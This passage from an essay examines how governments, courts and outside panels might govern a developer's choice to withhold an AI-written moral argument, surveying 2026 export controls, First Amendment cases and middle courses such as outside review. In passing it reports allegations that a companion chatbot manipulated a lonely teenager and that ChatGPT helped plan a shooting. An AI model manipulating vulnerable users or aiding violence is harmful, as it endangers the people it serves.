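Governments became much more involved in model releases in 2026. In June, Anthropic disabled its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all customers after the US government imposed export controls on them, as DiMolfetta reported in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (2026). The government cited national security, and the order drew widespread criticism, according to Digital Journal's *US order cutting access to Anthropic's AI models sparks criticism* (2026). Two weeks later, officials asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and let them approve access customer by customer, as Stan reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (2026).

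By October the administration had a framework for releasing models but hadn't made it public. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders couldn't tell which models the framework covered or who was allowed to read it. This falls well short of Thompson's requirement that a democracy decide openly what its officials may keep secret. The concerns in June were about security, not persuasion, but a government that used unpublished rules to withhold moral arguments would be very hard to hold to account. Europe's Code of Practice is more modest because it requires companies to assess harmful manipulation but doesn't tell them which arguments to publish.

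The biosecurity board did better on accountability. It published its vote and the minority's reasons, so anyone can see what the dispute was about. Self-interest was more of a concern, because the board advised the agency that had funded the research. According to *H5N1*, an online timeline of the affair, the board also had no power to enforce its advice and needed the journals' editors to cooperate.

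Courts can enforce their decisions and act fast. In April 2026 a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's ChatGPT account blocked after his former girlfriend sued. OpenAI had suspended the account the day before she sued. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that, according to her lawyer, the judge took less than one business day. But the judge had one woman to protect and one account to block. Nobody can sue over an argument they have never heard of, and a judge who has to estimate the danger to unknown victims is no better placed than the developer.

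A developer could send the text to a panel that outsiders appoint, and sign a contract that lets the panel order publication. The panel would then have the power that the biosecurity board lacked, and no official would decide which moral arguments people may read.

### Why the state is different

The First Amendment to the United States Constitution limits what government may do to speech, so a private developer that withholds the 3,000 words violates nobody's constitutional rights. A law against publishing them would face serious objections. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a state may punish advocacy of violence or lawbreaking only if the speech is intended to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. An essay for general readers would rarely meet that test, even if one reader in 100,000 later hurt someone. Courts are even more suspicious of orders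 that stop publication in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, although the government said publication would endanger national security.

A law that forced the developer to publish would have constitutional problems too. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI companies have a right to editorial control over their training data, objectives and guardrails, relying on the Supreme Court's 2024 decision about social media in *Moody v. NetChoice*. In August 2026 a federal court in San Jose treated a platform's decisions to block speech as protected, but not its decisions to recommend it, according to Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), which strongly criticises the ruling. If other courts extend this distinction to AI,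 a developer would have stronger legal protection for withholding an argument than for promoting it.

The state can also influence a company's choice without banning anything. In 1964 the Supreme Court held that awarding damages for speech is an exercise of state power. Tone (2026), in *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, cites a count of nearly 100 liability suits against AI developers and predicts that companies facing broad liability will close off whole subjects because they can't review every answer in advance. Tone, who writes for the free-speech group FIRE, wants courts to treat most chatbot answers like books. In one precedent, a court refused to hold a publisher liable after two people who trusted its mushroom guide needed liver transplants. A developer that withholds an argument for fear of a lawsuit is making its own choice, but the courts have helped to shape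 it. Informal requests from officials also shape such choices, though in 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing views the government dislikes.

### Is a model's output speech?

All of this assumes that the First Amendment covers a model's output, which American courts haven't settled. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself following months of intimate exchanges with its companion chatbot. Judge Anne Conway ruled in 2025 that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but she declined to rule at that early stage that the chatbot's words counted as speech. The case settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her decision.

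*The Listener's First Amendment* (Dobson Santiago, 2026) compares this with *Walters v. OpenAI*, in which a radio host sued because ChatGPT had falsely described him as an embezzler. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. She applied ordinary defamation rules, including constitutional protections for people who publish mistakes about public figures, but did not decide whether a chatbot's output is speech.

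Later disputes haven't settled it either. In September 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images while Elon Musk's company xAI challenges it. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office welcomed the decision in *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026), quoting the court's view that the public interest tipped "steeply in favor of the State". But the judge didn't decide whether the law violates the First Amendment, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026). He found only that xAI hadn't shown the required immediate, irreparable harm.

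A suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University may produce a clearer answer. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a widow alleges ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack, and has told a federal court that OpenAI can't use the First Amendment as a defence. Even a ruling against OpenAI might reveal little about how the law treats arguments, because help with planning is closer to a recipe than to an argument.

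People who deny that the output is speech usually argue from how the machine works. Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* draws on a well-known 2021 paper to argue that a language model strings words together by probability, with no intention to communicate. The usual reply appeals to the audience's rights, as the Supreme Court did in *Lamont*, the case about communist propaganda sent by post. At a panel held by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026), Barthold said that Aristotle has no First Amendment rights but living people have a right to read him. Megan Iorio of the privacy group EPIC, on the same panel, was more cautious, saying that some of what developers do when they build a chatbot is expressive and much of it isn't. EFF warns that without any protection the government could ban chatbots that criticise it.

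Dobson Santiago proposes that the First Amendment should cover the ideas a system expresses but not the way a company designed it. A parent could then sue over a chatbot's lack of age checks, but a state couldn't ban the opinions in its output. He concedes that design and expression are often hard to separate, since a chatbot that uses manipulative language to hold a lonely teenager's attention is defective because of what it says. The 3,000 words are an easier case because a law against them would directly target their premises and conclusion. If courts adopt the audience's point of view, an American ban on the text would probably fail even though a machine wrote it.

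### The middle courses in the invented case

If the argument is sound, people need to know the reasons for it. With only the conclusion, they would have a true belief they couldn't defend, and any rebuttal would contain a mistake. The developer would do better to publish the text or a faithful summary, with a note on the situations the argument doesn't cover. Delay would prolong the harm to anyone the restraint is hurting.

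If the argument is unsound, showing it to more specialists is the most useful option, because one who finds the flaw gives the developer a rebuttal to publish. A fixed publication date works badly if nobody has found the flaw by then, since the developer must either break its promise or publish an error it can't answer. Announcing only the conclusion is worse, because it spreads the false belief and hides the faulty premise from anyone who might notice it.

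If nobody can tell whether the argument is sound, the developer can still rule out announcing the conclusion alone, which works badly either way. Reviewing the argument further and depositing it with an outside body are useful in both cases and leave the developer free to publish later. Setting a date to review the decision is also safer than setting a date to publish, as long as someone outside the company takes part in the review and announces the result.

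The two specialists who suspect a flaw may be able to say which premise bothers them. The developer could then publish that premise as an open question without revealing the argument that depends on it. Any philosopher could work on it, and if one refuted it, the developer could publish the 3,000-word argument with the refutation attached.
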